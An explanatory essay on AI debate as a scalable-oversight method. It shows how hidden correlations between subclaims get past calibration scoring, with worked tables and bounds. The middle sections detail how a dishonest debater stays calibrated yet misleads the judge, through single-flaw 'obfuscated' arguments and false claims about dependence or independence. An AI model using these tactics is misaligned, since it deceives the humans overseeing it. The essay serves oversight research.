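# How hidden correlations between subclaims get past calibration scoring in AI debate

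## Debate, subclaims and the scoring of probabilities

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for people to check directly. Two AI debaters argue over the answer to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which of them to reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method for training in *AI safety via debate*. They reasoned that a debater rewarded for winning many such arguments should learn to give answers that survive an opponent's attack. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues regarded as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting.

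Researchers now train language models through debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the rewards come from a weaker language model that stays unchanged throughout training. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate helps human judges correct their judgments, while its effect on weaker language models ranges from significant improvement to a loss of accuracy.

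*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses code review to show how a single debate runs. One debater, the programmer, has written a large change to a program, and the other, the reviewer, looks for faults. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The programmer defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to an outside software library, saying that the library does not behave as the programmer assumes. The programmer cites the documentation, and the reviewer answers that the program runs with a different version of the library. The judge can then decide by checking the version, without having read the program.

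A debater supports a claim with subclaims, and each of those with further subclaims, forming a tree that ends in statements the judge can check. If every claim splits into ten for four levels, the tree ends in 10,000 statements, and the debate reaches only one of them. The judge trusts the other 9,999 because the opponent wanted to win and was free to attack any of them. Elizabeth Barnes, who ran debate experiments at OpenAI, told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2021 that a transcript on its own should not necessarily convince anyone. It is evidence only if we assume that the opponent played well and raised the objections that mattered.

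How much a few checks can establish also depends on the aggregation rule, which determines whether the claim is true given which subclaims are true. Under "all must hold", one false subclaim among a hundred makes the claim false, and a judge who checks ten at random will miss it nine times out of ten. Under "most must hold", the judge's odds can be much better. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, consider a claim that is true if most published papers on a topic are correct and support it, and a debater who says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers do, so the debater has lied about at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of the two thirds said to support the claim. One random check among those two thirds exposes a lie with a probability of at least 1/4, and ten checks all miss at most about 6% of the time.

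### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments from late 2019 in which people acted as both debaters and judges. Debaters who understood physics argued over short, tricky questions in front of judges who did not. One question was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. The researchers wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read and decide. In free conversation the dishonest debater often dodged the questions that mattered, so the researchers divided the debate into rounds. In each round, each side made two to four short claims and the other side objected, and the next round dealt with one disputed objection.

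This still left arguments too big for either debater to survey. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, called this the problem of obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument supports a false claim and contains a flaw that both debaters know exists but neither can locate. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an everyday example. A programmer submits a change that puts all the logic for some task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but a reviewer can hardly say where, and the programmer probably doesn't know either. If the two debate the function line by line, nearly every line they reach will be fine.

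An honest debater can answer an obfuscated argument only by saying that each step has a small chance of being wrong, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. In both cases the judge faces a long, complicated argument, with one debater calling a flaw too unlikely to worry about and the other insisting that there is one somewhere. Checking individual steps rarely helps the judge tell the two cases apart, because almost every step in the obfuscated argument is correct too. Barnes and Christiano gave a recipe in formal logic for arguments with exactly one false step, and as far as they could tell, a debater could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had studied. Barnes later told Filan that they had not firmly shown this by experiment; they had made a number of such arguments and looked them over.

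### Scoring a stated probability

A debater may know only how likely each step is to be wrong, so Barnes and Christiano let debaters state probabilities. This required them to change the reward. Suppose the right probability for a subclaim is 98%, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge prefers whichever number was closer to the truth, the dishonest debater wins whenever the subclaim is true, which is 98% of the time. Training debaters to win would therefore teach them to overstate their confidence. Barnes and Christiano's solution was to score the probabilities with a proper scoring rule and train debaters to maximize their expected score instead of their chance of winning.

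A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a penalty. The rule is proper if forecasters expect the lowest penalty when they state what they believe. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to weather forecasting and to a paper of 1950 by Brier, who wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play. Write p for the stated probability that a subclaim is true, and y for the outcome, 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The two most common rules are:

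- the Brier score, (p − y)²
- the log score, which is −log p if the subclaim is true and −log(1 − p) if it is false

Lower is better here, though some authors reverse the sign.

Plenty of reasonable-looking rules are not proper. If the penalty were the plain distance between p and y, a forecaster who believed 98% would do best to say 100%, with an average penalty of 0.020 against 0.039 for the honest number. Squaring the distance repairs this. When subclaims of a certain kind are true with frequency q, the average Brier penalty is

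q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster has no influence over the last term, and the term before it vanishes only at p = q.

For the subclaim with a right probability of 98%, the penalties come out as follows, with natural logarithms:

| Rule and stated probability | If true (98% of the time) | If false (2% of the time) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score, 98% | 0.0202 | 3.91 | 0.098 |
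| Log score, 99.99% | 0.0001 | 9.21 | 0.184 |
| Brier score, 98% | 0.0004 | 0.9604 | 0.0196 |
| Brier score, 99.99% | 0.00000001 | 0.9998 | 0.0200 |

The overclaimer still gets the better score 98% of the time, but only by a little, and the rare failures more than cancel the gain. Overclaiming nearly doubles the average penalty under the log score but raises it by only 0.0004 under the Brier score, a difference that an unreliable judge's errors could easily hide. Barnes and Christiano used the log score. Their measure, the KL distance, is the difference between the two average log scores, about 0.086 here.

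Scoring of this sort can require the judge who supplies the outcomes to be extremely confident. Barnes and Christiano laid out an honest argument with about 30 statements, expanding less than half of the tree. The largest disagreement at the bottom of the tree was roughly 100% against 96%. A judge would often have had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side at that level, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

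### Calibration is weaker than knowledge

A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, give the example of a calibrated weather forecaster. When this forecaster announces a 60% chance of rain, it rains on 60% of those days. Similarly, when a calibrated debater assigns a probability of 80% to a set of subclaims, about 80% of them are true.

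A debater can be perfectly calibrated while knowing almost nothing. Suppose 800 of 1,000 subclaims are true. A debater who assigns the base rate, 80%, to every subclaim is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell the true ones from the false ones. A second debater assigns 95% to 500 subclaims, of which 475 are true, and 65% to the other 500, of which 325 are true. This debater is also perfectly calibrated but knows more about which subclaims are true.

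The Brier score distinguishes the two debaters, averaging 0.16 for the first and 0.1375 for the second. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) gives the classic explanation that the Brier score is the sum of a calibration part and a refinement part. The refinement part measures how well the forecaster's groups separate true subclaims from false ones. In this example the calibration part is zero for both debaters, so their scores differ only in refinement.

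A good calibration record on its own is thus poor evidence that a debater knows anything. Foster and Hart recall a 1998 result by Foster and Vohra that a forecaster can guarantee long-run calibration whatever the outcomes. On every measure of calibration error known before *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), a forecaster who always states the base rate does at least as well as one who reports honestly. A judge who rewarded only low calibration error would therefore reward debaters for withholding what they know.

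### What 80% means for a claim that is simply true or false

A debater can give 80% to a subclaim such as "this function returns the right value" even though it is already true or already false. On one reading, the number expresses the debater's uncertainty, which doesn't require a future event. In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) requires only that the predictor not have the answer. Gopalan and Hu add that a fully determined world, if complex enough, can look random to a predictor with limited means.

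On the other reading, the number is a frequency. In Höltgen's account, the difference between 0.6 and 0.9 shows up over many predictions. We expect about 60 of 100 events to occur if each was given a probability of 0.6, and about 90 if each was given 0.9. The frequency depends on which cases we count together. Gopalan and Hu point out that two calibrated forecasters can give 60% and 30% for rain on the same day without contradiction, because they group the days differently.

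A judge can check a stated probability only as a frequency over many debates. A single debate ends with a subclaim that proved true or false, and neither result refutes an estimate of 80%. The protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues shows how the two readings of a probability fit together. One debater, the prover, offers the subclaims, and the other, the estimator, states their probabilities. Suppose one subclaim in twenty is false and neither debater has any idea which, so the estimator gives each a 5% chance of being false. In that debate the number matches none of the twenty, since nineteen are certainly true and one is certainly false. Over many such debates, though, the subclaim that the prover picks for closer inspection will be false about one time in twenty, and the prover cannot offer a better number. The protection that Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove against a dishonest prover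 therefore holds on average over many questions, but not necessarily for each one.

### Marginal, joint and conditional probability

So far, each probability has been for a single subclaim. A conclusion usually depends on several subclaims, and then three kinds of probability matter. Suppose we make two subclaims about each of 100 similar programs. Subclaim A is that the code that reads a file is correct, and subclaim B is that the code that saves the file is correct.

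| | B holds | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| **A fails** | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The marginal probability of a subclaim is its probability taken alone. It is 80% for each subclaim, as shown by the totals in the margins of the table. The joint probability is the probability that both A and B hold, which is 72%. The conditional probability of B is its probability given that A holds, or given that A fails. If A holds, it is 72 out of 80, or 90%, and if A fails, it is 8 out of 20, or 40%.

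The subclaims are dependent because those last two figures differ. A programmer who got the reading right has probably got the saving right too. If the subclaims were independent, both figures would be 80%, and the joint probability would be 80% of 80%, or 64%. If the conclusion is that the whole program works, and the aggregation rule is "all must hold", the conclusion's probability is the joint probability.

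A debater who states 80% for A and 80% for B has correctly given the judge two totals from the margins of the table. Over many programs, the debater will be perfectly calibrated on these subclaims, and no other pair of fixed numbers would score better on average under a proper scoring rule. But the conclusion depends on the 72 in the corner of the table, which the debater never stated. Barnes and Christiano noticed in 2020 that separate probabilities can leave something out, and they added a rule for answers that depend on one another. Can a debater still misrepresent the conclusion if the probability of every subclaim is right?

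## Why scores on single subclaims cannot see the whole

How often each of two subclaims is true doesn't determine how often both are true. Among the 100 programs, the code that reads a file is correct in 80, and the code that saves it is also correct in 80. If the 20 reading faults and the 20 saving faults are in different programs, 40 programs are broken and 60 work. If they are in the same programs, 20 are broken and 80 work. A debater who states 80% for each subclaim is right in both cases and can expect the same score in both.

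| How the faults fall | Both subclaims hold | Only one holds | Both fail | Average total Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never in the same program | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Independently | 64 | 32 | 4 | 0.32 |
| As in the earlier table | 72 | 16 | 12 | 0.32 |
| Always in the same program | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0.32 |

### The expected score depends only on the marginals

The penalties agree for a general reason. Suppose an argument has n subclaims. Write qᵢ for the true marginal probability of subclaim i, pᵢ for the probability the debater states, and S(pᵢ, yᵢ) for the penalty when the outcome is yᵢ. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, whether or not the terms depend on one another. The expected total penalty is therefore the sum, over all the subclaims, of

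qᵢ S(pᵢ, 1) + (1 − qᵢ) S(pᵢ, 0).

The marginal probabilities qᵢ are the only facts about the world in this formula, so every joint distribution with the same marginals gives the same expected penalty.

The debater's statements about dependence don't affect the score either. Suppose two debaters state the correct marginals, but one falsely adds that the subclaims are independent, while the other truthfully adds that they cannot all be true. The formula includes neither statement, so the debater who lied has the same expected score as the one who told the truth. The proof works for any scoring rule and any weights on the subclaims.

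Statisticians know this limit from forecasting. In *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, Ziel and Berk (2019) study forecasts of a quantity at several future times and call the weighted sum of the scores for each time a marginal score. Such a score can identify the true marginal distributions, they write, but not the correlation structure. Forecasters still use marginal scores. Ziel and Berk mention a large 2014 energy forecasting competition that weighted all the single-time scores equally.

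Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024) point out in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* that the true distribution gets the best expected score under any proper scoring rule, but other forecasts can tie with it unless the rule is strictly proper. For example, the squared error of a rainfall forecast depends only on the forecast's mean, so a forecaster with the right mean and the wrong spread gets no penalty. The Brier and log scores are strictly proper for a single subclaim. When they are added up over an argument, the total is still proper but not strictly proper, because all forecasts that give each subclaim its true probability get the same expected score, however they describe the dependence between subclaims.

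Many joint distributions can share the same marginals, because n subclaims have only n marginal probabilities, while a full joint distribution takes 2ⁿ − 1 numbers to specify. That is three numbers for two subclaims, 15 for four, and more than a million for 20.

A debate typically ends with one checked statement, so the judge can rarely count how often both subclaims about the same program fail together. If the choice of branch is unrelated to where the errors are, the judge's record over many debates is a list of single subclaims, each marked true or false, and the frequency of each mark depends only on the marginals. No statistic computed from this record can reveal dependence between subclaims, so a better rule for scoring single subclaims would not help. Scoring the debater's probability for the whole claim would help, but the judge would need to know whether that claim is true, which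 is what the debate was supposed to settle.

### How far the conclusion can move

If the marginals are right and the dependence is unknown, how wrong can the conclusion be? For the rule "all must hold", George Boole and Maurice Fréchet gave the answer long before anyone proposed AI debate:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all hold) ≤ the smallest pᵢ.

The upper bound holds because the subclaims cannot all be true more often than the least likely of them is. The lower bound depends on the expected number of false subclaims, which is the sum of each subclaim's chance of being false. The chance that at least one subclaim is false cannot exceed this sum, and it equals the sum when no two subclaims are ever false together. The lower bound is therefore 1 minus the sum, or zero if the sum is more than 1.

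Nobody can narrow these bounds given only the marginals. Salako (2025), in *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds*, shows why with a picture. A line of length 1 represents all possibilities, and each subclaim is a strip laid over it, with a length equal to the subclaim's probability. The subclaims all hold where all the strips overlap. Sliding or cutting the strips can change the overlap without changing any strip's total length. The overlap is as long as the shortest strip when the gaps the strips leave are all in the same place, and it shrinks to the lower bound when the gaps are spread out so that no two coincide.

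The range widens quickly as an argument gets longer. For subclaims that are each 95% likely, the probability that all hold can be:

| Number of subclaims | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 90.25% | 95% |
| 5 | 75% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 50% | 60% | 95% |
| 20 | 0% | 36% | 95% |

Dependence between subclaims hardly matters when there are only two, but with twenty, the expected number of false subclaims reaches one. The conclusion can then be certainly false even if the probability assigned to each subclaim is correct.

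### Four steps, exactly one of them false

The appendix to Barnes and Christiano's post contains an argument that exactly meets the lower bound. A dishonest debater defending a false claim F picks a statement A that, as far as anyone in the debate can tell, is as likely to be true as false. The debater then offers the subclaims "A" and "if A, then F", which together imply F. In formal logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since F is false, "if A, then F" is false when A is true, and true when A is false. So exactly one of the two subclaims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one, as far as anyone in the debate can tell.

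The debater can now split each subclaim again. To defend any statement X, pick another even-odds statement D and claim both of these:

- if D, then X
- if (if D, then X), then X

When X is true, both statements are true. When X is false, exactly one of them is false. If D is true, it is "if D, then X", and if D is false, it is the longer statement. So however often the debater repeats this split, an argument for a false X contains only one false step.

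Splitting "A" with a statement B, and "if A, then F" with a statement C, gives the four steps in Barnes and Christiano's example:

- Step 1.1: if B, then A
- Step 1.2: if (if B, then A), then A
- Step 2.1: if C, then (if A, then F)
- Step 2.2: if (if C, then (if A, then F)), then (if A, then F)

| Case (each has probability 1/4) | The only false step |
|---|---|
| A false, B true | 1.1 |
| A false, B false | 1.2 |
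| A true, C true | 2.1 |
| A true, C false | 2.2 |

Each step is true in three cases out of four, so 75% is the correct probability for each. A debater who states it will be perfectly calibrated over many arguments of this kind, and nobody who is ignorant of A, B and C can do better. The conclusion needs all four steps, and its probability depends entirely on what the judge believes about how they are related:

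- If the judge takes the steps to be independent, it is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 32%.
- If the debater persuades the judge that the steps stand or fall together, it is 75%.
- In fact it is 0, because one step is always false.

Flaws are exclusive when exactly one of them occurs. If an argument has n steps and the flaw is equally likely to be in any of them, each step is true with probability 1 − 1/n. Splitting the argument into more steps therefore makes each step more likely to be true, but the conclusion stays false.

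| Steps | Each step | Judge assumes independence | Judge believes they stand or fall together | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 31.6% | 75% | 0% |
| 16 | 93.75% | 35.6% | 93.75% | 0% |
| 64 | 98.4% | 36.5% | 98.4% | 0% |
| 1,024 | 99.9% | 36.8% | 99.9% | 0% |

The probability that every step is correct approaches 1/e, about 36.8%, if the steps are independent, and approaches 100% if they are all correct or all wrong together. In the earlier tree of 10,000 statements, the correct marginal probability of each statement would be 99.99% if there were a single flaw of this kind.

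If an argument's n subclaims are never all true together, at least one is false every time, so the expected number of false subclaims is at least one. The average of their correct marginal probabilities is therefore at most 1 − 1/n, and it reaches that limit only if exactly one subclaim is false every time. This means an obfuscated argument with a single flaw looks as convincing as a certainly false argument can when its marginals are correct.

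The dependence between any two steps is also very weak. Suppose exactly one of 100 steps is false, and each step is 99% likely to be true. If a judge learns that a particular step is true, the probability of any other step falls only from 99% to 98.99%, because the flaw must be in one of the remaining 99. Only a judge who had confirmed 99 steps could conclude that the last one must be false.

Such arguments don't need formal logic. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, like Barnes and Christiano, use the example of factoring large numbers. Suppose a number N is the product of two different large primes, and a dishonest debater says that N is prime. N would be prime if no whole number from 2 to the square root of N divided it, so the debater cuts this range into intervals and claims that each contains no divisor. The smaller prime lies in one interval, so exactly one claim is false. Both debaters can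 run a quick test that shows N is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. An honest debater who reliably knew which interval to dispute could use that knowledge to factor N.

Barnes and Christiano did not think that this example would defeat debate, since an honest debater might persuade the judge that factoring is hard and that failing to find the flaw therefore means little. They were more worried about ordinary arguments, for which they gave a looser recipe. The dishonest debater looks for a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong. They then argue for the subclaim, argue that it implies the answer, and repeat the procedure on both parts. Whether this recipe works for any claim is less certain than the logic of the four steps. In a 2025 comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes called it "definitely plausible" that the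 recipe fails for arbitrary claims, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organised.

### What the honest opponent knows and cannot state

An honest opponent of the four-step argument knows that one of the steps is false but cannot tell which. That knowledge would be enough to reject the claim, but the opponent cannot express it through any choice of marginal probabilities for the steps.

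Barnes and Christiano make the point with two subclaims, A and B. The honest debater is confident for other reasons that A and B cannot both be true, but has no idea which one is false, and so gives each 50%. An opponent who knew that A and B were either both true or both false could also give each 50%, and so could an opponent who knew that they were independent. All three state the same two numbers, but the probability that both subclaims hold is 0 for the honest debater, 50% for the first opponent and 25% for the second. Barnes and Christiano's remedy was to have debaters state later probabilities conditional on earlier answers.

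The honest opponent could try to convey that the whole argument fails by stating a lower probability for one of its steps. With four steps and a judge who multiplies the probabilities, stating 0% for one step would bring the product down to zero, the correct answer. But that step is true 75% of the time, so the opponent's average Brier penalty for the four steps together would rise from 0.75 to about 1.31. Under the log score, the average penalty would be infinite. The proper scoring rule thus penalizes the opponent for using the probabilities of individual steps to signal the truth about the whole argument.

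In the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the opponent can express dependence between subclaims. As the estimator, it states a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims, so it can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. The protocol draws a combination at random from this joint distribution, applies the aggregation rule to it, and compares the result with the probability that the estimator gave the claim a round earlier. But when the debate moves down to one subclaim, it keeps only that subclaim's marginal probability. In the final round, the judge compares one subclaim's probability with whether that subclaim is true. The protocol therefore checks the stated dependence against the estimator's own earlier probability, but never against the truth of several subclaims at once.

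A dishonest estimator can exploit the same freedom. Suppose all 100 steps of an argument are true, but the estimator claims that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This gives each subclaim a probability of 99%, which is only one percentage point off, yet it changes the conclusion from certainly true to certainly false. The Brier penalty is 0.0001 per subclaim, or 0.01 for the entire argument. Unlike the debater who defends the four steps, this estimator gets the marginals wrong, but by so little that a judge will struggle to notice.

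### The useful lie depends on the aggregation rule

When flaws are mutually exclusive, at most one subclaim is false at a time. A single false subclaim defeats an argument that needs every subclaim to hold, but not one that needs only a majority. For example, suppose an argument has 11 subclaims, each true with probability 10/11, or about 91%. The table compares the rule that all 11 must hold with the rule that at least six must.

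| How the flaws occur | Conclusion if all must hold | Conclusion if at least six must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one subclaim is false every time | 0% | 100% |
| Independently | 35% | 99.98% |
| All are false together, or none is | 91% | 91% |
| Six are false together one time in six, otherwise none | 83% | 83% |

Every row has the same marginals, and therefore the same expected scores. A dishonest debater who needs all the subclaims to hold wants to hide that their flaws exclude one another. The debater's best strategy is to tell the judge that the subclaims share a common basis, so they are either all true or all false. This raises the conclusion's apparent probability from 0% to 91%.

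A dishonest debater who needs only a majority wants to hide errors with a common cause, and the best way to do that is to claim that the pieces of evidence are independent. The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* points out that a blind spot common to all the evidence doesn't change the error rate of each piece, so spot checks on single pieces find nothing unusual.

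The worst case for the majority rule is the one in the table where six subclaims fail together. The conclusion fails only if at least six subclaims are false at once. Since on average one is false, this can happen at most one time in six, and it happens that often only if exactly six are false whenever any are. Salako proves the general result for any rule of the form "at least k of n". If each subclaim has probability p, the conclusion's probability can fall as low as 1 − n(1 − p)/(n − k + 1), or zero if that is negative. Setting k = n gives the lower bound of Boole and Fréchet.

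Dependence can therefore do far more damage under the "all must hold" rule than under the majority rule. With the same marginals, the conclusion's probability can be anywhere from 0% to 91% under "all must hold", and from 83% to 100% under the majority rule. Li and colleagues express the contrast in terms of how hard an error is to detect. If one of n otherwise true subclaims, chosen at random, is false, an "all must hold" conclusion fails, but each marginal shifts by only 1/n.

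Someone who attacks a true claim has the opposite interest. If all the subclaims must hold, the dishonest opponent alleges that some subclaim must be false. If only most must hold, they allege that the evidence all comes from one bad source. Honest opponents will make both allegations too, so the judge cannot dismiss either on principle.

### False statements and judges who multiply

A judge can reach the wrong probability for the whole argument in two ways. The debater may make a false statement about dependence, such as "these steps stand or fall together", or may say nothing about dependence and the judge may multiply the subclaims' probabilities without being asked to. In the second case, every statement in the debate can be true, so a rule against lying would not prevent the error. The first problem requires a way to test the debater's statement, while the second may only require better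 instructions for the judge.

When a conclusion requires every subclaim to hold, failing to mention correlations does limited harm. Let s be the expected number of false subclaims. Multiplying the marginals gives at most e⁻ˢ, and the true probability is at least 1 − s. The gap between these bounds is largest at s = 1, where it is 1/e, so multiplying can overstate the conclusion's probability by at most about 37 percentage points. Mutually exclusive flaws spread over many steps produce this worst case. Even then, a judge who accepts only conclusions above 50% will reject the argument, because the product is only about 37%. If the marginals are right, a product of at least 50% means the true probability is at least about 31%, and a product of at least 90% means it is at least 89%.

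To win with exclusive flaws, then, a debater usually has to persuade the judge not to multiply the steps' probabilities, but honest debaters often need to do the same. For example, one piece of software might carry out all 300 steps of a calculation, with a 99% chance of getting every step right and a 1% chance of getting every step wrong. Each step is 99% likely to be right, and so is the conclusion, but a judge who multiplies will put the conclusion at 5%. The honest debater has to say that the steps are either all right or all wrong, and a dishonest debater would say the same about 64 steps that contain exactly one flaw. The scores on single steps don't help the judge tell which debater to believe.

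Under a majority rule, a debater can mislead the judge just by not mentioning that the subclaims are correlated. The judge may assume independence without being prompted, and that assumption makes the conclusion look almost as reliable as it could. In the example with 11 subclaims, a judge who assumes independence expects the conclusion to fail in about one case in 5,700. If the subclaims fail six at a time, it fails in one case in six.

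## Evidence that is said to be independent

Suppose a debater supports a claim with nine studies, each of which reaches the right answer 80% of the time, and the judge sides with the majority. If the studies err independently, the majority is wrong in about 2% of cases. If all nine rely on the same database, and its errors make them all wrong 20% of the time and all right otherwise, the majority is wrong in 20% of cases. Each study is 80% reliable in both situations, so a debater who states 80% for each gets the same expected score.

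A shared failure occurs when pieces of evidence that look independent fail together because of a common cause. Adding more studies makes the majority conclusion far more reliable if the studies are independent, but it doesn't help if they all rely on the same database.

| Pieces, each 80% reliable | Majority wrong if independent | Majority wrong if all fail together | Worst possible |
|---|---|---|---|
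| 9 | 2.0% | 20% | 36% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 20% | 38% |
| 101 | about 1 in 100 billion | 20% | 40% |

As with the earlier 11 subclaims, the worst case is a bare majority being wrong together. Nine studies make an average of 1.8 errors per case, so exactly five can be wrong together in up to 1.8/5, or 36%, of cases.

### How many independent pieces the evidence is worth

One way to measure the loss is to ask how many independent pieces would be as informative as the correlated ones. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two pieces, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. Record each piece as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let v be the variance of this number. The share of wrong pieces among n then has variance

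v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

For m independent pieces, the variance would be v/m. The two are equal when

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r),

which is the effective number of independent pieces. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, takes the formula from Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling and applies it to panels of language models. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r but never exceeds it.

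| Pieces | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8.3 | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.5 |
| No limit | 100 | 10 | 2.5 |

With a correlation of only 0.01, a million pieces of evidence are worth fewer than 100 independent ones.

The effective number measures how much the share of wrong pieces varies from case to case, not how often the majority is wrong. In the nine-study example, if all nine fail together, the correlation is 1 and the effective number is 1. If exactly five fail whenever any do, the correlation is 0.375 and the effective number rises to 2.25, but the majority is wrong almost twice as often as when all nine fail together. If exactly four are wrong in 45% of cases and none in the rest, the correlation is 0.22 and the majority is never wrong.

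### The independence condition in prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues needed independent evidence for the first version of their protocol, in which a prover offers subclaims and an estimator states their probabilities. An honest prover can count on winning only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion changes little when the marginal probabilities are slightly off. In June 2025 they called a problem "s-supported" if each subclaim has s independent pieces of supporting evidence, and proved that a majority vote over enough such pieces makes the argument stable. The proof needs the pieces to be independent so that the chance of a wrong majority shrinks exponentially as their number grows.

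The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* also quotes their warning that this independence "cannot be verified via calls to the oracles". The oracle is the human judge, and a call is a question to the judge about one statement. Suppose the judge examines all nine studies in a debate and finds them all correct. The studies could still be unrelated, or they could all use the same database. Independence depends on how errors coincide over many cases, so no answer about a single study can establish it.

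The judge can also be the common cause. If a judge tends to trust a certain kind of study too much, the judge's nine verdicts can be wrong together even when the studies have nothing in common. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that human judges' biases are highly correlated over time and between judges. It lists the independence of evidence as an open problem and gives the s-supported condition as an example of an assumption that needs it. Its questions for researchers include how to test the condition for a given topic and whether debaters could argue about independence itself.

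The July 2026 version of the protocol drops the s-supported condition and the theorem based on it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues now require only that an honest prover have a stable argument, and they prove that an honest estimator can avoid losing on average to a dishonest prover even when the argument is unstable. This removes an assumption that nobody could check, but it doesn't help a judge determine whether a body of evidence is independent.

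Whether the new guarantee helps depends on how the prover words the subclaims. If each has the form "study 1 is right that the drug works", a faulty database makes them false together, and the estimator can express that in its joint probabilities. If each instead has the form "study 1 reports that the drug works", all nine may be true, and a judge can confirm each by reading the study. The debate will then correctly establish that most studies report a benefit, but the drug may still be useless. The theorem assumes that true answers to the subclaims, combined by the aggregation rule, give the true answer to the claim. With the second wording, a shared failure violates that assumption before the debate starts.

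### A blind spot behind all the evidence

The August 2026 forum post is an informal note about the June 2025 version. Its author doesn't work on debate protocols and had not had the argument checked by anyone who does, but accepts that the theorem is correct given its assumptions. If the note's shared blind spot occurs as often as an honest piece of evidence would be wrong, the majority fails at that same rate, however many pieces the prover adds.

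The author also asks how bad things can get if the judge knows both the error rate and the pairwise correlation. Write w for the chance that a piece is wrong, and suppose it is below one half. For a very large number of pieces, the chance of a wrong majority is at most

r w(1 − w) / (r w(1 − w) + (½ − w)²).

This follows from Cantelli's inequality, which uses a quantity's variance to limit how often it can exceed its mean by a given amount. Here the quantity is the share of wrong pieces. Its mean is w, and its variance approaches r w(1 − w) as the number of pieces grows. The majority is wrong when the share exceeds one half.

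The bound holds, but the note wrongly calls the shared blind spot the worst case for any given correlation. For pieces that are 80% reliable with a correlation of 0.01, the bound is 1.7%. To reach it, a dishonest prover needs a hidden condition, present in 1.7% of cases, that makes a bare majority of the pieces wrong. A blind spot that makes every piece wrong creates more correlation each time it occurs, so at the same correlation it can occur in only 0.25% of cases.

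The formula also overstates the danger when the correlation is high. For these pieces it is exact up to r = 0.375. At r = 1 it gives 64%, although pieces that always err together are wrong only 20% of the time. The correct worst cases for a very large number of pieces are:

| Correlation | Ceiling on the effective number | Majority wrong at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.7% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 8.2% |
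| 0.1 | 10 | 15% |
| 0.375 | 2.7 | 40% |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 30% |
| 1 | 1 | 20% |

The top row shows how misleading the effective number can be. With about 100 independent pieces of evidence, the majority would be wrong about once in 100 billion cases, but with correlated evidence that has an effective number of 100, it can be wrong in 1.7% of cases, roughly as often as with nine independent pieces.

As a partial defence, the note suggests estimating the correlation from many past debates with the same prover and not trusting a majority vote when the bound on that correlation is too high. A prover could defeat this by offering independent evidence until it has a good record, then switching to correlated evidence. The prover also chooses what the pieces of evidence have in common, and an auditor who doesn't know what that is may group them in a way that hides the correlation.

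### Sound research that shares an assumption

Subclaims can fail together even when no debater is dishonest. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which AI agents do the research needed to make the next generation of AI safe. That research feeds into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). The paper argues that this estimate could be disastrously overconfident even if every piece of research behind it is correct to within its stated uncertainty.

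In one example, an agent writes ten papers, each giving some evidence that its successor isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, together they make scheming very unlikely. But all ten might assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. If that theory is wrong, none of the ten is good evidence, and the true probability of scheming is much higher than we would estimate by treating them as independent.

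Bowkis and colleagues trace such correlations to the agents, the reviewers and the research process. Agents that share weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes, human reviewers share biases, and papers share methods and concepts. AI agents can also produce far more papers than people can, which makes unnoticed connections between them more likely. A reviewer could base the assessment on a few key papers picked by an agent, but would then have to trust the agent's choice.

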